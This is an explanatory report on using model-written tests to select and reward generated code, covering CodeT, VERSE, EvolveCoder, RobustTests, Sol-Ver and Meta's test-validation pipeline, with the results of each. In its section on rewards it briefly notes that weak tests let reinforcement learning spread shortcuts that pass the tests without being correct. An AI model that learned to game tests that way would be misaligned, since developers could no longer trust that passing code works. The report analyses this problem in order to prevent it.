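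The rule fails when a misreading is more common. Another task requires sorting a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The description awkwardly calls this sum "sum(first index value, last index value)", and some solutions added up every value in the list instead. Four of these solutions passed 138 tests, for a score of 552, while three correct ones passed 158 tests, for a score of 474.

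As with a majority vote, drawing more samples doesn't correct a shared misreading. If 60 of 100 solutions and 60 of 100 tests share one, and the rest are correct, the wrong group scores 60 × 60 = 3,600 and the correct group scores 40 × 40 = 1,600. With twice as many solutions and tests in the same proportions, the scores are 14,400 and 6,400.

Choosing solutions by this score raised the pass@1 of a stronger OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, but only from 0.7% to 2.1% on the much harder CodeContests problems. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct solution that was not in the top group. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model failing to understand the problem description.

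CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, reached 36.7% on HumanEval when CodeT used CodeGen's own tests, and 47.7% when it used tests from a stronger model, code-davinci-002. The stronger model's tests were more accurate and presumably also less likely to repeat CodeGen's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues used the rule only to choose answers to benchmark problems, but a pipeline could also use it to select training data. In 2026, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* compared a new selection method against the rule, and *Consistency Meets Verification* adapted the rule to discard bad tests when no trusted solution exists.

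### Ranking answers for fine-tuning

Jiang, Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to fine-tuning data in *VERSE*. A model writes 100,000 instructions, with 20 answers and 20 checking scripts for each. Some answers are text rather than code. For example, if a question asks what a line of JavaScript will print, the model can write a script that tests whether the stated output is right.

VERSE scores an answer y to an instruction x as

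R(y|x) = P(c|x) × P(s|y, x)ʷ

P(c|x) is the share of answers that behave like y on the scripts, and P(s|y, x) is the share of scripts that y passes. The exponent w is larger when answers to the instruction generally pass and the model checks them consistently, so the scripts get more weight when they seem trustworthy.

Suppose answer A behaves like 60% of the answers and passes 80% of the scripts, while answer B behaves like 30% and passes all of them. With w = 1, A scores higher, 0.48 to 0.30. With w = 4, A's score falls to 0.6 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.25, below B's 0.30.

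The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring answer to each instruction and drops the instruction if that score is zero. This leaves about 50,000 instructions, and Jiang and colleagues trained on 40,000 of them. They report an average improvement of 7.6% for several models on tasks that include writing, repairing and explaining code. But the same model writes the answers and the scripts, so if it misreads an instruction the same way in both, both parts of the score can rise.

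### Tests that separate good candidates from bad ones

Agreement cannot separate correct solutions from wrong ones if the tests are so easy that both pass. The best test-writing prompt in Gureja and colleagues' experiments therefore called for tests that some solutions would fail. Two projects from 2026 develop this idea into full pipelines.

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) started with 75,084 contest problems and removed near-duplicates, leaving 30,437. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote these as harder problems, with about 20 tests each. Eight open-weight models then each wrote eight solutions per problem, giving 64 candidates. The pipeline ran every candidate on every test and used the results to request new tests in two ways.

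1. To find missed cases, it set aside tests that nearly every candidate passed. It then selected the two candidates with the highest pass rates and three whose results differed most from one another. A model saw these five programs with their results and wrote tests for cases that the existing tests had missed.
2. To separate similar programs, the pipeline selected five candidates with nearly identical results. The model had to write tests that at least one of them would pass and at least one would fail.

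After each round, the pipeline removed tests that fewer than 10% of the candidates passed, since these were probably wrong. It kept at most five tests with the same pattern of passes and failures. It also dropped problems that had fewer than five tests left or that more than 60 candidates solved perfectly.

Across the first set of tests and three rounds of additions, the average number of tests per problem rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of candidates that passed all the tests fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate does not prove that the tests are better, because wrong tests would lower it too.

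They then used the tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.8% across several coding benchmarks before this training, 46.6% after training with the first set of tests, and 49.0% after training with the final set. The final set also covered about 2,800 more problems, which may explain some of the difference.

EvolveCoder has no trusted solution, so it evaluates each test by how the candidates perform on it. This can fail in two ways. If only five of the 64 candidates handle a difficult case correctly, the 10% rule removes the test for that case. If 30 candidates share a mistake, they pass a test with the same mistake in its expected output, while the correct candidates fail it. That test counts as a good one in the pipeline because it separates the candidates.

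### Tests built from faulty code

Zhang, Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a trusted solution. Their method, RobustTests, adds tests to existing contest problems (*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, August 2026).

1. A model writes faulty programs for a problem. The pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, so that the remaining faults are fairly subtle. If several programs fail the same tests, it keeps one.
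2. The model reads a batch of faulty programs and writes tests intended to make at least one of them fail.
3. A second program, also written by a model, checks that each input obeys the rules of the problem, such as the maximum length of a list.
4. The trusted solution computes the expected output. The test stays only if at least one faulty program then fails it.
5. The pipeline groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and draws from every group, so that it doesn't fill the set with tests for the same mistake.

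Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on about 3,300 problems of medium difficulty, with about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench when trained with the problems' original tests, 67.8% with the new tests, and 66.2% with tests from the best of four other methods. Writing tests from faulty code and choosing a varied set of tests each raised the score by about 1.5 points when used alone.

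The input checks rejected about 30% of the generated tests as invalid, but when people inspected the accepted tests, about 10% were still invalid. If invalid tests were spread evenly across problems, a problem with 40 tests would have only a 1.5% chance of having none (0.9⁴⁰). If they also always rejected correct code, the model could hardly have learned from the rewards, so the invalid tests are probably concentrated in certain problems or often harmless. An invalid test can be harmless because two correct programs may well give the same output even for an input that breaks the rules.

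To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues added partial rewards. A solution that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and any other earns 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. This raised the LiveCodeBench score to 68.4%. Without the check on inputs, the score was 66.0% with all-or-nothing rewards and 67.2% with partial rewards, so partial rewards helped more when the tests were worse.

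### Training one model to write both code and tests

Training the model that writes the tests can also improve them. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. At first, the model solved 38.6% of the MBPP tasks, but only 18.6% of its test sets had every expected output right. Having it reason step by step and take a majority vote on each output raised the share of fully correct test sets to 31.4%. But using these improved tests to choose between several solutions lowered the share of correct answers from 38.6% to 35.0%.

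Sol-Ver has the model write problems inspired by snippets of open-source code, then solutions and tests for each problem. If at least one solution passes all the tests, the pipeline treats that solution and the tests as correct and fine-tunes the model to write both. In the first round, 45% of the examples had a solution that passed all the tests.

Preference training then teaches the model to favour one answer over another to the same prompt. For code, the pipeline contrasts a passing solution with a failing one. For tests, it contrasts the accepted expected output with a different output the model proposed for the same input. The improved model then generates the data for the next round.

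| Measure (%) | MBPP, start | MBPP, after three rounds | LiveCodeBench, start | LiveCodeBench, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6 | 41.0 | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Expected outputs correct | 42.7 | 51.8 | 20.1 | 41.5 |
| Wrong solutions that pass the tests | 12.8 | 9.6 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

The model became much better at working out expected outputs, but its tests let through nearly as many wrong solutions to LiveCodeBench problems as before. Most of the improvement in solving those problems came from the first round of fine-tuning, which raised the score to 24.9%. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning how to answer, because it started with no instruction tuning.

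Lin and colleagues also tried accepting pairs in which the solution failed some tests. When a solution had to pass only one test to serve as the better answer, the number of training pairs doubled to 25,525, but the MBPP score fell from 40.8% to 36.0%. Requiring solutions to pass at least 75% of the tests worked as well as requiring them to pass all of them.

Sol-Ver has no outside check, so a mistake that appears in both the code and the tests enters the training data for writing code and for writing tests. The model also learns to write tests after seeing the solution, and Konstantinou and colleagues found that models miss more faults when they work in that order.

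### Testing the tests on known solutions

A developer who has both correct and wrong solutions to a problem can measure how often the tests accept each kind. In July 2026, researchers at Meta did this for *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a project to train models to write faster code. They first needed tests that would reliably reject wrong programs, even fast ones.

1. They started with 12,275 contest problems. After they removed overlaps with benchmarks and poorly written problems, 6,706 of the rest had both correct and wrong human solutions in Python. They ran the solutions again and discarded those labelled correct that failed, leaving 3,928 problems.
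2. CWM, Meta's open-weight coding model, wrote ten programs for each problem, each of which generated 15 test inputs. Up to ten correct human solutions ran on these inputs. The pipeline accepted a set only if at least two solutions gave the same output for all 15. This produced 430,215 tests.
3. The pipeline marked a test for removal if more than 20% of the correct solutions ran out of time on it, or more than 40% crashed or gave a different output. Limits on the number of removals kept this step from discarding most of a problem's tests.
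4. The pipeline dropped a problem if more than 25% of its correct solutions now failed, if more than 5% of its wrong solutions still passed, or if fewer than five correct solutions remained.

This left 3,061 problems. Further steps, which included adding tests of speed, reduced the number to 2,723.

The researchers examined 257 problems before applying the removal rules. On average, 8.3% of wrong solutions passed the original tests, and the generated tests lowered this to 2.1%. The share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from almost 100% to 90.0%. If half the solutions are correct, then by the earlier formula the generated tests raise the share of kept code that is correct from 92% to 98%, but they also reject a tenth of the correct code.

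Individual problems show why the known correct solutions are needed.

| What the added tests did | Wrong solutions that passed, before → after | Correct solutions that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Found real bugs, including three in solutions labelled correct | 32.9% → 0% | 98.3% |
| Used inputs so large that most programs ran out of time | 5.3% → 0% | 11.8% |
| Included an input that broke the problem's rules | 27.6% → 0% | 48.0% |
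| Covered details of a hard problem that the original tests had missed | 20.3% → 3.0% | 80.5% |

In the first three cases, the added tests rejected every wrong solution, so a developer who had only wrong solutions would have thought all three test sets were excellent. Running the tests on correct solutions shows that two of the sets are unusable as they stand. The last case is less clear, because the tests also rejected a fifth of the solutions labelled correct. After examining the problem by hand, the researchers concluded that it was hard and that the original tests had been too weak, so they kept the problem.

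The method needs many human solutions to each problem, so it works for old contest problems but not for tasks a model has just invented. It also removes problems with several valid answers, because it compares outputs directly. The wrong solutions came from people, whose mistakes are more varied than those of models, so the tests may let through more wrong code from a model than these rates suggest.

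The additional correctness tests did not clearly improve the model. CWM solved 56.4% of LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning with the original tests and 55.3% with the additional ones, a difference well within the likely error. The project was designed to improve speed, though, and it did so without lowering correctness on held-out problems from its own collection.

Meta releases open-weight models, and so does Ant Group, where most of the RobustTests researchers work. Their 2026 papers describe research datasets, not the data used to train those models. In both papers, a model proposes the test inputs, trusted code produces the expected outputs, and the researchers check whether the tests are strict enough by running them on incorrect programs.

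### Rewards and fixed datasets

Researchers tested Semi-Instruct, the Excel checks and VERSE by fine-tuning models on the data, and Sol-Ver by fine-tuning and preference training. They used only reinforcement learning to test EvolveCoder, RobustTests and Meta's checks on known solutions. Those reinforcement learning results may not hold for a fixed dataset, where strict tests have different drawbacks.

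Harder tests remove hard questions from a filtered fine-tuning dataset. In reinforcement learning, those questions can stay in the pool. The model learns little from them while every attempt fails, but it may solve them later in training.

Weak tests are also more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in filtering a fixed dataset. The model makes many attempts, and training makes whatever passes more likely, so a shortcut that the tests miss can become more common. A fixed dataset contains only the false passes that occurred when the model generated it. More demanding tests therefore probably help more, and have smaller drawbacks, when they supply rewards than when they filter examples.

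Rewards and filters also treat partly correct solutions differently. RobustTests gives a solution that passes 39 of 40 tests less than a tenth of the full reward, so training still strongly favours one that passes all 40. A fine-tuning filter with a threshold of 39 tests or fewer would accept the same solution, and the model would then be trained on it as much as on one that passes every test, unless the developer gave it less weight.
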